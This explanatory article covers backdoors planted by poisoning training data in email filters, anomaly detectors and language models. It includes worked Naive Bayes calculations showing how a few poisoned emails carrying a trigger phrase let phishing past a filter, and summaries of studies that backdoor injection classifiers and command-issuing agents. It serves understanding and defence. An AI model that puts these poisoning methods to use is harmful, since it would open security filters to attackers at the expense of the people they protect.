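# Backdoors planted through poisoned training data in email filters and anomaly detectors

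## Security filters, their training data and what a backdoor is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that the model learned from training examples an attacker tampered with. When an input contains the trigger, a sign chosen by the attacker, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. It handles all other inputs as usual. Backdoors are an obvious concern in security software, where a model often classifies emails, files or network connections as harmless or harmful.

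Suppose an attacker gets a batch of doctored messages into the mail that a company's email filter trains on. After training, the filter delivers any phishing email that contains a particular phrase, say "per the Thornbury schedule", but still quarantines phishing emails without it. It still stops nearly all spam and rarely loses a legitimate message, so its monthly figures look the same as last year's. Nobody at the company has a reason to search for the phrase, since no ordinary email contains it, and the attacker can use it again with a different lure.

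Researchers have built models that behave like this in the laboratory. It is harder to say whether someone could do the same to a filter in use, and much of the answer depends on how these systems learn and where their training examples come from.

### How the models decide and what they train on

An email filter learns from two piles of messages, spam and legitimate mail, which the trade calls ham. SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter of the 2000s, shows the principle with little machinery. It splits each message into tokens (mostly words, plus pieces of the header) and counts how many spam and how many ham messages contain each one. As Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) set out in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, the raw spam score of a token *w* is

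P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [ N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w) ]

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain *w*. A token that is equally common in both piles scores 0.5, and one that occurs only in spam scores 1. SpamBayes then blends the raw score with a fixed prior guess *x*, so that a token with little evidence behind it does not swing the result:

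f(w) = [ s · x + N(w) · P(w) ] / [ s + N(w) ]

Here N(w) counts all training emails that contain *w*, and *s* sets the weight of the guess. For a new message, the filter takes up to 150 tokens whose scores are furthest from 0.5. It combines those scores into one number between 0 and 1, using a standard statistical method for combining independent tests. By default, SpamBayes marks the message as ham if the number is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. Many later filters use a neural network instead of the counts, but they depend on the two piles just as much.

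An anomaly detector usually trains on a record of normal activity, without examples of attacks, and raises an alarm when new activity departs from that record. On a network, the record often consists of flows, which are summaries of single connections that include ports, duration, packet counts and sizes. A simple detector treats each flow as a point in space, stores the average of the normal points, and raises an alarm for any point too far from that average. More complex detectors learn to compress and rebuild normal records, and raise an alarm when a rebuilt record differs too much from the original. In its pure form, the method uses no labels, so whatever happened during the training period counts as normal, including anything an intruder was doing at the time.

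Malware scanners are trained on files labelled malicious or benign. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, describe how security companies assemble these files. The scanners they studied use static features, which the software extracts from a file and its metadata without running it. Satisfactory detection requires tens to hundreds of millions of training files, and companies get many of these from threat feeds, to which anyone can submit a file. The labels often come from running several antivirus engines on each submission. So many files are needed mainly because harmless software varies so much. Companies write their own programs, popular products exist in many versions, and different compilers turn the same source code into different files. A scanner trained on too little of this variety will flag legitimate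 programs.

All three kinds of model become outdated as their data change. Spammers and people who write ordinary mail both change their wording, so Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organization would retrain SpamBayes periodically, for example every week. The signals monitored in an industrial plant shift as it runs, so operators often retrain detectors on recent data. New malware and new releases of ordinary software keep arriving in the feeds. Retraining is also a defence against attacks. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), a review of early attacks on spam filters, describes an experiment by Lowd and Meek in which retraining the filter stopped every attack they tried, even when the new training data contained attack mail. Graham-Cumming concluded that regular retraining was vital.

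So an operator cannot freeze a good model and stop worrying about its data. Each round of retraining uses examples from outside, including some from the attackers the model is supposed to stop.

### The definition and its two measures

Severi and colleagues give a definition precise enough to test cases against. Let F be a model trained on untampered data, and let F_b be the tampered one. Write X for clean inputs and X_b for malicious inputs that carry the trigger, and let 1 stand for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless". An ideal backdoor then meets three conditions:

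F_b(X) = F(X)  and  F(X_b) = 1  and  F_b(X_b) = 0

The tampered and untampered models give the same results on clean inputs. When a malicious input contains the trigger, the untampered model flags it and the tampered one lets it pass. The untampered model has to flag the input for this to count as a backdoor, because if it would have let the input pass anyway, the poisoning contributed nothing.

Real backdoors only approximate this, so researchers measure how close they come. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) defines the two usual measures. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

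Suppose a tester runs 10,000 trigger-free emails and 200 phishing emails with the Thornbury phrase through the company's filter. The filter classifies 9,890 of the trigger-free emails correctly, a clean accuracy of 98.9 percent, and delivers 190 of the phishing emails, an attack success rate of 95 percent. Suppose also that an otherwise identical filter, trained on the same mail without the poisoned examples, classifies 9,900 of the trigger-free emails correctly and delivers 10 of the phishing emails. The poisoning raised the attack success rate from 5 percent to 95 percent and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, too little for any operator to notice in the monthly figures.

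The 200 emails in the example are all phishing because only malicious inputs should count when measuring how often a backdoor works in a security model. Gao and colleagues' wording covers any test input that contains the trigger, which suits an image classifier with many classes but can mislead in a filter with two. If a tester added the trigger phrase to 800 ham and 200 phishing emails, and the filter delivered all of the ham and half of the phishing, it would have classified 90 percent of the emails as harmless, even though the attack worked on only half of the phishing emails.

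Backdoors took their present form in image recognition. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues built a classifier of US street signs that read a stop sign as a speed limit when it had a special sticker on it, but still showed state-of-the-art performance on the user's own validation images. In a simpler demonstration with handwritten digits, a small square in the corner of the image triggered the error more than 99 percent of the time, according to Gao and colleagues, who also trace earlier neural-network backdoors back to 2013. The attacker in *BadNets* was the outside firm that trained the network for the user. Severi and colleagues doubt that this fits the security industry, where companies tend to train their own models or at least control the training software. An outside attacker can then tamper only with the training data.

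### What a backdoor is not

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the nearest thing to a standard vocabulary for this subject. It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker can control. An attack on integrity, such as a backdoor in a security filter, makes the model give answers that serve the attacker. An attack on availability makes the system useless to the people who rely on it. Privacy attacks, which extract information from a model, form a separate branch.

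Evasion is a far more familiar attack than a backdoor. The evader changes the input and not the model, for instance by rewording a phishing email until the filter passes it. NIST classes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. A backdoor attacker therefore has to act twice, perhaps months apart, and the first step can fail without the attacker finding out. Severi and colleagues see an advantage in that a single trigger can get many different malicious files past the scanner, whereas an evader usually has to work on each one.

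Poisoning can also degrade a model on all inputs until it is unusable, which NIST calls availability poisoning. Operators can usually detect this because the damage shows up in standard performance metrics. The attack doesn't suit someone who wants lasting access to a company's inboxes, because it leads operators to switch off the filter and replace it.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on only one or a few inputs, which makes it harder to notice. The attacker chooses these inputs beforehand, so the attack needs no trigger, but the attacker must know them during training. A backdoor can work on phishing emails written after training, as long as they contain the trigger.

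Drift causes more confusion, since a model that slowly gets worse may have been attacked or may just be old. Graham-Cumming tested deliberate drift by letting a filter retrain on every message according to its own verdict, then sending it spam whose body was a single random eight-letter word. Each new word diluted the statistics of spam words in general. Before the attack, the filter caught 99.80 percent of the 3,417 spam messages in a corpus of his own mail. After 341,700 one-word messages, it caught just under 97 percent, and 101 real spam messages got through. He called the attack impractical. Even if it were practical, it would not be a backdoor, because it helped every spammer alike and did not favor any particular message.

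Backdoors are harder to distinguish from other poisoning in anomaly detectors. NIST describes attacks on industrial control systems in which the attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later misses the real attack. NIST classifies these as availability attacks, although a missed attack looks more like an integrity violation by its own definitions. Such a detector has a backdoor if it still raises the alarm for an activity in general and stays silent only when a chosen pattern accompanies it. It doesn't have one if the poisoning has only widened the range of activity it treats as normal, because any intruder whose activity falls in the added range will then pass.

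The remaining route is direct editing of the model, which NIST calls model poisoning. Someone with access to the company's servers could replace the model file or flip bits of the model in memory, as Gao and colleagues describe for a malicious program that shares a server with its victim. The resulting model can meet all three conditions of the definition, so its behaviour will not reveal how the rule got there. The route matters to the defender because a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, would expose a swapped model file but not a model that the company trained on poisoned mail, since that file is exactly the one the company's own training produced.

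### The attacks on SpamBayes

The best-known early poisoning of an email filter is useful mostly because it was not a backdoor. Nelson and colleagues set out to make SpamBayes block legitimate mail. They assumed that an attacker could send messages that would end up in the training set, but that the attacker controlled only the body of each message, not the header, and that the filter always trained on attack mail as spam. Their messages came from a public collection of 92,189 emails built around the mail of the energy company Enron.

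In a dictionary attack, every attack email contains a huge list of words. When the filter trains on these emails as spam, it learns to treat each listed word as slightly stronger evidence of spam. One version used the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet newsgroups and worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. When attack emails made up 1 percent of a training set of about 10,000 messages, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36 percent of legitimate email.

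The formula for P(w) explains how so few messages could do this. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, a word that occurs in 18 ham messages and 2 spam messages has a raw score of 0.10, a good sign of ham. Adding 100 attack emails that all contain the word to the spam means it occurs in 102 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.85. A more common word, which occurs in 450 ham and 50 spam messages, also starts at 0.10, but the same attack raises its score only to about 0.25. Most words in any language are rare, so attack emails that contain a long word list change many scores at once.

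The one percent figure understates how much text the attack added, though, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledged. At 2 percent of messages, the Usenet attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original training set. Anyone who checked message sizes would have noticed them.

In their subtler, focused attack, the attacker tries to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam full of words that the bid will probably contain. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000 (6 percent, though the paper prints 16), an attacker who guessed only 30 percent of the target's words changed the filter's classification of 60 percent of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half of the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32 percent. These percentages are rough because the experiment used only twenty target emails.

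Neither attack involved a trigger. The attacker did nothing at the time of use and waited for other people's mail to fall into the trap. Both attacks also pushed in the wrong direction for a phisher, although Nelson and colleagues noted that a ruined filter might drive its owner to switch it off, after which all spam arrives. They added that their rule about labels was a restriction they had chosen, and that attack emails labelled as ham could enable stronger attacks that put spam into the inbox. That is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker's examples carry false labels, and it is the more direct way to a backdoor. (Clean-label poisoning does without the false labels.)

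In the same experiments, Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new email and discards the email if it makes the filter noticeably worse on a set of known messages. In a preliminary test, the defence caught every dictionary email and flagged no ordinary spam. It could not pick out the focused attack emails, because they damaged the filter's handling of a future message that was not in the known set. Much the same limit applies to backdoors, since a trigger phrase that occurs in no ordinary mail would also be missing from that set.

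### Hard cases

Phishing can get past a filter that nobody has poisoned if it contains words the filter associates with legitimate email. At a law firm, for example, "deposition" might appear in hundreds of legitimate emails and almost no spam, so a phishing email with a few such words could get through. Graham-Cumming reviews several attempts of this kind. In his own test, only 0.04 percent of spam padded with random words got through. Wittel and Wu got spam past SpamBayes by adding 50 common English words, although critics objected that their test emails had hardly any header information. Lowd and Meek succeeded against a simple filter by adding words that were more common in legitimate email than in spam.

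From the outside, "deposition" looks just like a trigger, but it fails the middle condition because the untampered filter already classifies the message as harmless. Using it is therefore evasion. An evader has to find a word that works, which can be slow, whereas a poisoner can pick one. Graham-Cumming found a small set of useful words by sending a single user 10,000 spam messages containing random words, each with a remote image that signalled when the message arrived. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction for patterns that fool a clean image classifier on almost any picture. They call such a pattern a sort of "ghost" backdoor and observe that its shape depends on the model, whereas a trigger can be anything the attacker likes.

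An attacker might also poison a filter to strengthen a word that the filter already treated as a weak sign of legitimate email. The poisoning is then responsible for only some of the phishing emails that get through. If the untampered filter delivers 40 percent of phishing emails containing the word and the tampered one delivers 95 percent, the poisoning accounts for 55 percentage points. A study that reported only the 95 percent would overstate the effect of the poisoning.

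Accidental shortcuts are more troublesome for this definition. If every training message with a certain unsubscribe footer happened to be ham, because the footer came from one legitimate newsletter service, the filter would learn that the footer means ham, and a phisher who copied it would get through. People who build test collections know about this hazard. Those who built the collection that Nelson and colleagues used took care that the spam they added had no obvious artefacts to give it away. In the footer case nobody tampered with anything, so F and F_b are the same model and, by the definition, there is no backdoor. Yet the learned rule could be identical to one that an attacker planted by sending harmless newsletters with that footer for a year.

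Inspecting the model alone cannot guarantee that a backdoor will be distinguished from a rule learned from ordinary data. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Whether a rule is a backdoor therefore depends partly on who put the examples in the training data and why. An operator who only wants to fix the vulnerability may not care, but for an investigator who has to decide whether the company was attacked, the origin of the training messages may be the only evidence.

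A trusted-sender rule is easier to classify. If an administrator tells the mail system to deliver everything from the payroll provider, a phisher who takes over an account at the provider can get any message delivered. The effect resembles a backdoor with the sender's address as its trigger. But NIST defines poisoning as interference with a model during its training, and the model didn't learn this rule. The rule is in a configuration file, where the administrator can read and delete it.

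It could still turn into a backdoor. If the mail system treats everything the rule delivers as ham and retrains the filter on it, phishing from the hijacked account becomes training data, and the filter may learn to associate phrases that recur in it with ham. Deleting the rule would not undo what the filter had learned. If the phisher had chosen one of those phrases for this purpose, the filter would have a true backdoor, which attackers could also use from other accounts.

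## How a model learns a trigger from poisoned examples

Ordinary training is enough to produce a backdoor once the poisoned examples are in the data. The process is easiest to follow in a Naive Bayes filter, which is similar to SpamBayes but simpler, because a reader can check every step with a calculator.

### A worked example

For each word *w*, the filter estimates how likely a spam message is to contain it, and does the same for ham:

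P(w | spam) = [ N_S(w) + 1 ] / [ N_S + 2 ]

P(w | ham) = [ N_H(w) + 1 ] / [ N_H + 2 ]

The symbols stand for the same message counts as in the SpamBayes formula. The added 1, known as add-one smoothing, rules out a probability of zero, which would let a single unfamiliar word settle the verdict. To judge a new message, the filter adds up one term for each word in it:

score = ln( N_S / N_H ) + Σ ln[ P(w | spam) / P(w | ham) ]

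The score is the log-odds that the message is spam. A score of zero means even odds, a positive score means spam, and a negative score means ham. The method is called "naive" because adding the terms treats each word as independent evidence, even when some words always appear together.

Suppose a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and "verify" occurs in 450 of the spam and 50 of the ham. The word then adds ln(451/51), or about 2.2, to a message's log-odds score. A phishing email with several such words can easily reach +12, or odds of about 160,000 to 1 that it is spam. Adding the name "Thornbury", which occurs nowhere in the training set, does not change the score, because its smoothed probability is 1/5,002 in both classes and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.

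Now an attacker gets 50 more emails into the ham training data, all containing "Thornbury". The word's probability in ham rises to 51/5,052, while in spam it stays at 1/5,002. The ratio is about 50, so the word shifts an email's score 3.9 units of log-odds towards ham. That alone would only lower the phishing email's score from +12 to about +8. But if each of the 50 emails contained five invented names, each name would shift the score by 3.9 units, or 19.6 in all. A phishing email with all five would then score −7.6, and the filter would deliver it.

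All five names came from the same 50 emails, so the filter counts one piece of evidence five times. The number of names matters more than the number of emails, because with *k* poisoned emails each name's value is only about ln(*k* + 1). Eleven poisoned emails would be enough to push this phishing email's score just below zero. Using 500 instead of 50 would raise each name's value only from 3.9 to 6.1.

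The poisoned emails barely change the scores of mail without the trigger. They make the ham set 1 percent larger, which moves the first term of the score by 0.01 towards ham. If they otherwise read like the company's normal mail, common words stay about as frequent in ham as before. Some versions of Naive Bayes also count the absence of a word as evidence, and in those versions the absence of the five names adds 0.05 towards spam. These shifts could change the verdict only on a message within a few hundredths of the threshold. The effect would be larger if the 50 emails contained only the five names. Every other word would then appear 1 percent rarer in ham, and the score of a message with 100 different words would move about one unit towards spam.

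### Correct labels and false labels

The 50 emails in the example could have been harmless newsletters that mention the five names, which would make the attack clean-label, or phishing emails that someone had marked as ham, which would make it dirty-label. The names end up with the same value either way, because the filter only counts how many ham messages contain them, regardless of whether the names are needed to explain the label.

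False labels even have a drawback here. If all 50 phishing emails contained "verify", that word would occur in 100 ham messages, and its value would fall from +2.2 to +1.5 in everybody's mail.

During training, software compares a neural network's answer on each example with the label and adjusts the weights in proportion to the error. In the simplest case, the network has one weight per word, and the adjustment depends on the gap between the predicted probability of spam and the label, which is 1 for spam and 0 for ham. If a newsletter containing the trigger is labeled ham and the network already gives it a 1 percent chance of being spam, the gap is 0.01 and the trigger's weight barely changes. If a phishing email containing the trigger is falsely labeled ham and the network gives it a 99 percent chance of being spam, the gap is 0.99 and the adjustment is about a hundred times as large.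 Thousands of correctly labeled phishing emails keep the weights of words like "verify" from changing much, so most of the correction goes to the trigger's weight.

Decision trees produce the same difference through a different mechanism. A tree sorts examples with yes-or-no questions about their features, using the question that best separates the labels at each step and stopping when a group contains only one label. A few questions about ordinary words will probably group the poisoned newsletter with other ham, so the tree doesn't need a question about the trigger. A phishing email with a false label is grouped with correctly labeled phishing, and the trigger may be the only feature that distinguishes it.

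Keeping the correct labels on poisoned images can weaken a backdoor attack on an image classifier. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two well-known clean-label attacks succeeded only 48.18 and 1.78 percent of the time when 10 percent of the images in the target class were poisoned. The researchers had to poison half of the class to make the attacks strong enough for testing a defence.

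Severi and colleagues call the clean-label approach a practical necessity against malware scanners, since independent antivirus engines assign the labels. An email attacker has more influence over the labels if the filter labels a message as ham when it is delivered or when a user clicks "not spam".

### BadNets and what happens inside a network

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues used false labels for street signs and digits. They first imagined two networks side by side, one doing the intended job and one detecting the trigger, with a final layer that chooses between their outputs. Because the user fixes the network's layout, an attacker cannot add a second network, so they asked whether training could fit both jobs into the original one.

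Researchers showed that a model could learn a trigger from poisoned images of handwritten digits. They copied training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner, changed the labels and added the copies to the training set. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.9 percent of the images with the bright pixel were classified as the false digit. That corner is dark in every unaltered image, so no clean example conflicted with the link between the bright pixel and the false label.

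Some of the pattern detectors in the first layer of the digit network had become dedicated to the trigger. The street-sign network had none, probably because signs appear at many sizes and angles, but three groups of neurons in its last image-processing layer were active only when the trigger was present. The backdoor also worked outside the data set. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. Part of the effect survived when they retrained the later layers of a backdoored network on Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9 percent on clean signs and 61.6 percent on signs with the trigger.

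A trigger can dominate a language model in a similar way. Most language models use attention, a mechanism that sets how much each word counts when the model interprets the others. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, compared attention in backdoored models with and without the trigger. In a clean film review, one part of the network concentrated on "brilliant", the word that carries the opinion. When the text contained the trigger "entirely", the attention shifted to that word. Removing the affected parts made the model more accurate on triggered reviews, which suggests that the shift is part of how the backdoor works. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, found that the trigger also dominated attention in BERT, a widely used language model, and two lighter relatives, and that the models' answers were unusually sensitive to the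 trigger word.

### What makes a trigger easy to learn

A rare word makes a better trigger because ordinary mail contains few or no examples that counteract the poisoned ones. In the Naive Bayes example, "Thornbury" was worth 3.9 units because no spam contained it. If it had occurred in just 10 of the 5,000 spam messages, the same 50 poisoned emails would have made it worth 1.5.

In neural networks, the effect of adding more poisoned examples is far from gradual. The best measurements for a security classifier are in Lelle (2026), *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Lelle trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to distinguish harmless prompts from "injections", which are prompts meant to slip hostile instructions into an AI system. The training set had 546 examples. Lelle copied some of the injections, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in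 front of the copies, and labelled them harmless.

Ten poisoned examples had no effect. The attack succeeded on average 31 percent of the time with 15 poisoned examples, 73 percent with 20 and 94 percent with 24, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed around 95 percent. The steep rise is clear, although the test set contained only 60 injections and, in the middle of the range, success rates differed by tens of percentage points between runs with the same number of poisoned examples.

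A trigger's success also depends on how much evidence it has to overcome, which is less for an email at +12 than for one at +25. Severi and colleagues describe this in terms of the boundary between the region a model treats as harmless and the region it treats as malicious. Poisoned examples can move the boundary if they are dense, if few ordinary examples lie nearby, or if the model was already unsure there. Severi and colleagues choose the features of their malware triggers accordingly. A trigger can also be too faint. When *RPP* (2026), a study of image classifiers, made triggers smaller while keeping the poisoning rate constant, every attack it tested had trouble keeping a high success rate.

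The type of model matters less than one might expect, at least when the attacker controls the labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) planted backdoors in several kinds of image classifier, including a linear one and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), with success rates of 96.67 to 100 percent. Poisoning as much as 20 percent of the data lowered the linear model's accuracy on clean pictures of clothing by 3.3 percentage points, the largest loss on that data set. However, small black-and-white pictures are a very easy case, and few attackers could supply a fifth of a company's mail.

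In Lelle's experiments, models with more capacity learned the trigger more easily. Lelle left the language model unchanged and trained only a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 53 percent of the time with the smallest adapter and 100 percent with the two larger ones, though all three did the legitimate task about equally well. A base model with 7 billion parameters also needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, reaching 58 percent success after five.

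### Words, phrases, style and combinations

Das and colleagues list rare words, misspellings, synonyms, particular sentence structures and changes of style among the triggers that have been used in text. Their own experiments used meaningless fragments such as "cf" and "tq", which are a common choice because they hardly ever occur in normal text and so do not affect the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

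A trigger phrase is unlikely to be typed by accident, which seems to make it safer for the attacker, but a model may learn only part of it. Naive Bayes splits "per the Thornbury schedule" into words, and only "Thornbury" gains much weight from the poisoning because the other three are already common in everyone's mail. Neural networks can learn a phrase as a unit but often respond to something less specific. Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter model reacted to any mention of an RFC, a type of internet standards document, with 96 percent average success, but mostly ignored citations of other standards in the same format (17 percent). A small model from another family responded to "per" instead, and let injections through whenever a prompt began with that word in lower case.

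So a model can learn a broader rule than the attacker intended. A filter that had learned "per" would let through phishing from people who didn't know about the backdoor, and the operator might notice. Lelle also tried a longer phrase made of everyday English words. This time the model learned a combination of several words, but the attack's success rate with 25 poisoned examples fell from 100 to 79 percent.

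A writing style or sentence structure can work as a trigger only if the model can detect it. Naive Bayes ignores word order, so it cannot learn a trigger made of an unusual sentence pattern, and it can detect a style only through the vocabulary. It also cannot learn a trigger that requires two words together, such as "invoice" and "orchid" in the same message, when each is harmless alone. It gives each word a fixed value and adds the values up, so it cannot give the pair extra weight. A decision tree can check for "orchid" after checking for "invoice", and a neural network can learn the pair too. In files and network records, where the features are sizes, counts and settings, a trigger is usually a combination of this sort.

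A trigger can also be a whole family of ordinary strings. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models to issue computer commands and planted a rule that made them run the attacker's script when a trigger appeared. One trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, and it worked even on paths that were not in the poisoned texts. In their largest model, this trigger succeeded on 92.7 percent of test prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. A string of rare punctuation marks succeeded on only 10.5 percent, so rarity alone does not determine how well a trigger works. The comparison is a little uneven because the path was part of the user's request, while the punctuation was in a block of extra text after it.

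### Share or number

Training on more mail does not protect a Naive Bayes filter from a trigger word that occurs only in the poisoned emails. With ten times as much mail (50,000 spam and 50,000 ham messages), the same 50 poisoned emails make "Thornbury" worth 3.93 units, slightly more than before.

The result is different when the trigger is a word that already appears in spam. If one spam message in 500 contains it and no ordinary ham does, the 50 poisoned emails make the word count 1.5 units towards ham in the small training set. In the large one, 100 spam messages contain the word, so it counts 0.7 units towards spam. The number of poisoned emails therefore determines the result when no other emails contain the trigger, but their share of the training set determines it when the number of other emails containing the trigger grows with the data.

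The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), used models that generate text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, for example 0.1 percent, which becomes an unrealistic amount for a large model. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word pieces). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained the opening of a genuine document, a trigger, and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the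 trigger. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and runs with different amounts of clean text.

One hundred poisoned documents did not plant the backdoor. With 250, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

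Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Anthropic limits its summary of the study to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects to applying the findings more broadly, because the main result concerns gibberish output and the largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

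Later experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they do not support the figure of 250. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that issues commands so that it would also upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Over 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Reaching their threshold of 90 percent success took at least 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 made up 49 percent of the data. Success became common at around 1,000 poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with their share of the data.

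Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data. They did find that a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later, clean stages, and more strongly in larger models, a question Souly and colleagues had left open. Their lowest poisoning rate works out at about 500,000 tokens, close to the volume of Souly's 250 documents. At that rate, they report only that the backdoor's success rate in the largest model stayed above zero.

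Adding clean training data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the model classified only 9.8 percent of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 percent.

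They attribute this to the first training set fitting two rules, one that labels the digits 0 to 4 as 7 and one that labels anything with a patch as 7. The clean images ruled out the first rule, leaving the second. Pallakonda and colleagues saw a related effect: when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of their backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger. An email filter trains on thousands of trigger-free messages of every kind, so its training data includes this contrast from the start. But in one of their language-model experiments, Clarke and colleagues still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, no matter how much clean data they added.

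Several features of text generators do not carry over to filters. A generator learns from every token, so each of the poisoned documents in Souly's study gave the model hundreds of gibberish tokens to learn from, while a labelled email gives a filter only one label. The attacker in that study also wrote both the trigger and the response, which corresponds to dirty-label poisoning. The study does not show that 250 correctly labelled examples would affect a classifier.

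The trigger also had less contrary evidence to overcome. No clean text showed the model what should follow the trigger, whereas a phishing email is full of words that count as spam. The fine-tuning experiment is closer to the filter case because the trigger had to override a refusal. But Souly and colleagues always used as many refused harmful requests as poisoned ones, and increased only the amount of harmless material. The Naive Bayes example, by contrast, had 5,000 spam messages and 50 poisoned emails.

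Model size is another reason for caution. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer poisoned examples, which would offset the extra clean text they train on. This offset wouldn't apply to a company that retrains the same small filter on more and more mail, because the clean text grows but the model doesn't. Lelle's classifier needed only about 25 poisoned examples, far fewer than 250, but its training set was smaller than many people's inboxes.

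## Backdoors in email filters

The most complete test of a backdoor in a spam filter used a quotation at the end of the message as the trigger, which many people would overlook. In *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) added the quotation to spam, labelled that spam as ham and trained a neural network on the result. The network then let through almost any spam that ended with the quotation.

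### A quotation as the trigger

The emails came from the SpamAssassin public corpus, a collection for testing spam filters. After discarding what they call null samples, Roychoudhury and Veldanda had 1,045 spam and 4,031 legitimate messages. They used 70 percent for training and split the rest evenly between tuning and testing. Their filter was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a message word by word and retains information about earlier words.

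They tested two triggers separately. One was a joke rhyme, "Roses are red, my screen is blue, I think I deleted, Sys32". The other was Blaise Pascal's apology for writing a long letter because he lacked the time to write a short one. The table gives averages over five runs for each trigger.

| | Rhyme | Pascal quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Spam without the trigger that the clean filter passed | 9 of 157 (5.7%) | 14 of 156 (9.0%) |
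| Spam with the trigger that the clean filter passed | 12.1% | 24.5% |
| Spam with the trigger that the backdoored filter passed | 100% | 99.4% |
| Clean accuracy, clean filter | 97.4% | 97.2% |
| Clean accuracy, backdoored filter | 97.9% | 97.9% |

The 99.4 percent means that the backdoored filter caught only one test message with the Pascal quotation. Clean accuracy rose slightly, and Roychoudhury and Veldanda write that the backdoored filter performs "comparably, if not better". The rise was about four or five emails in a test set of roughly 760, so it is probably due to chance. On ordinary spam, the filter with the rhyme backdoor missed two more messages than its clean counterpart, and the one with the Pascal backdoor missed six fewer.

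The second row of the table shows that some spam containing the triggers passed even the clean filters, which had never learned either trigger. The clean filters would have missed some of this spam anyway. The rest must have passed because of the triggers' words, which apparently resemble legitimate mail. People use "letter", "time" and "think" when they write to each other, so adding these words to a sales pitch makes it look a little more personal. This is evasion, as with "deposition" at the law firm. Of every 100 spam messages with the Pascal quotation, about 9 would have passed without it, another 16 passed because of its wording, and the remaining 75 passed because of the poisoning. For the rhyme, the figures are about 6, 6 and 88. Both backdoors are real, but the rhyme shows the effect of poisoning more clearly.

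It is less clear how much poisoning this took. Roychoudhury and Veldanda first write that they poisoned 10 percent of the training data, and a few lines later that they poisoned 10 percent of the spam in it and none of the ham. The training set contained about 3,553 emails, of which about 731 were spam. On the second, more specific reading, the attack used about 73 emails, or 2 percent of the training set. On the first, about 355 emails contained the trigger. If the researchers picked those at random, about 73 were spam with false labels and the other 282 were ordinary ham with a quotation at the end. Both readings would then give about the same number of false labels, but only on the first could correctly labelled ham have helped to teach the trigger. Another passage describes the attacker training on the clean and poisoned sets together, which would roughly halve both percentages.

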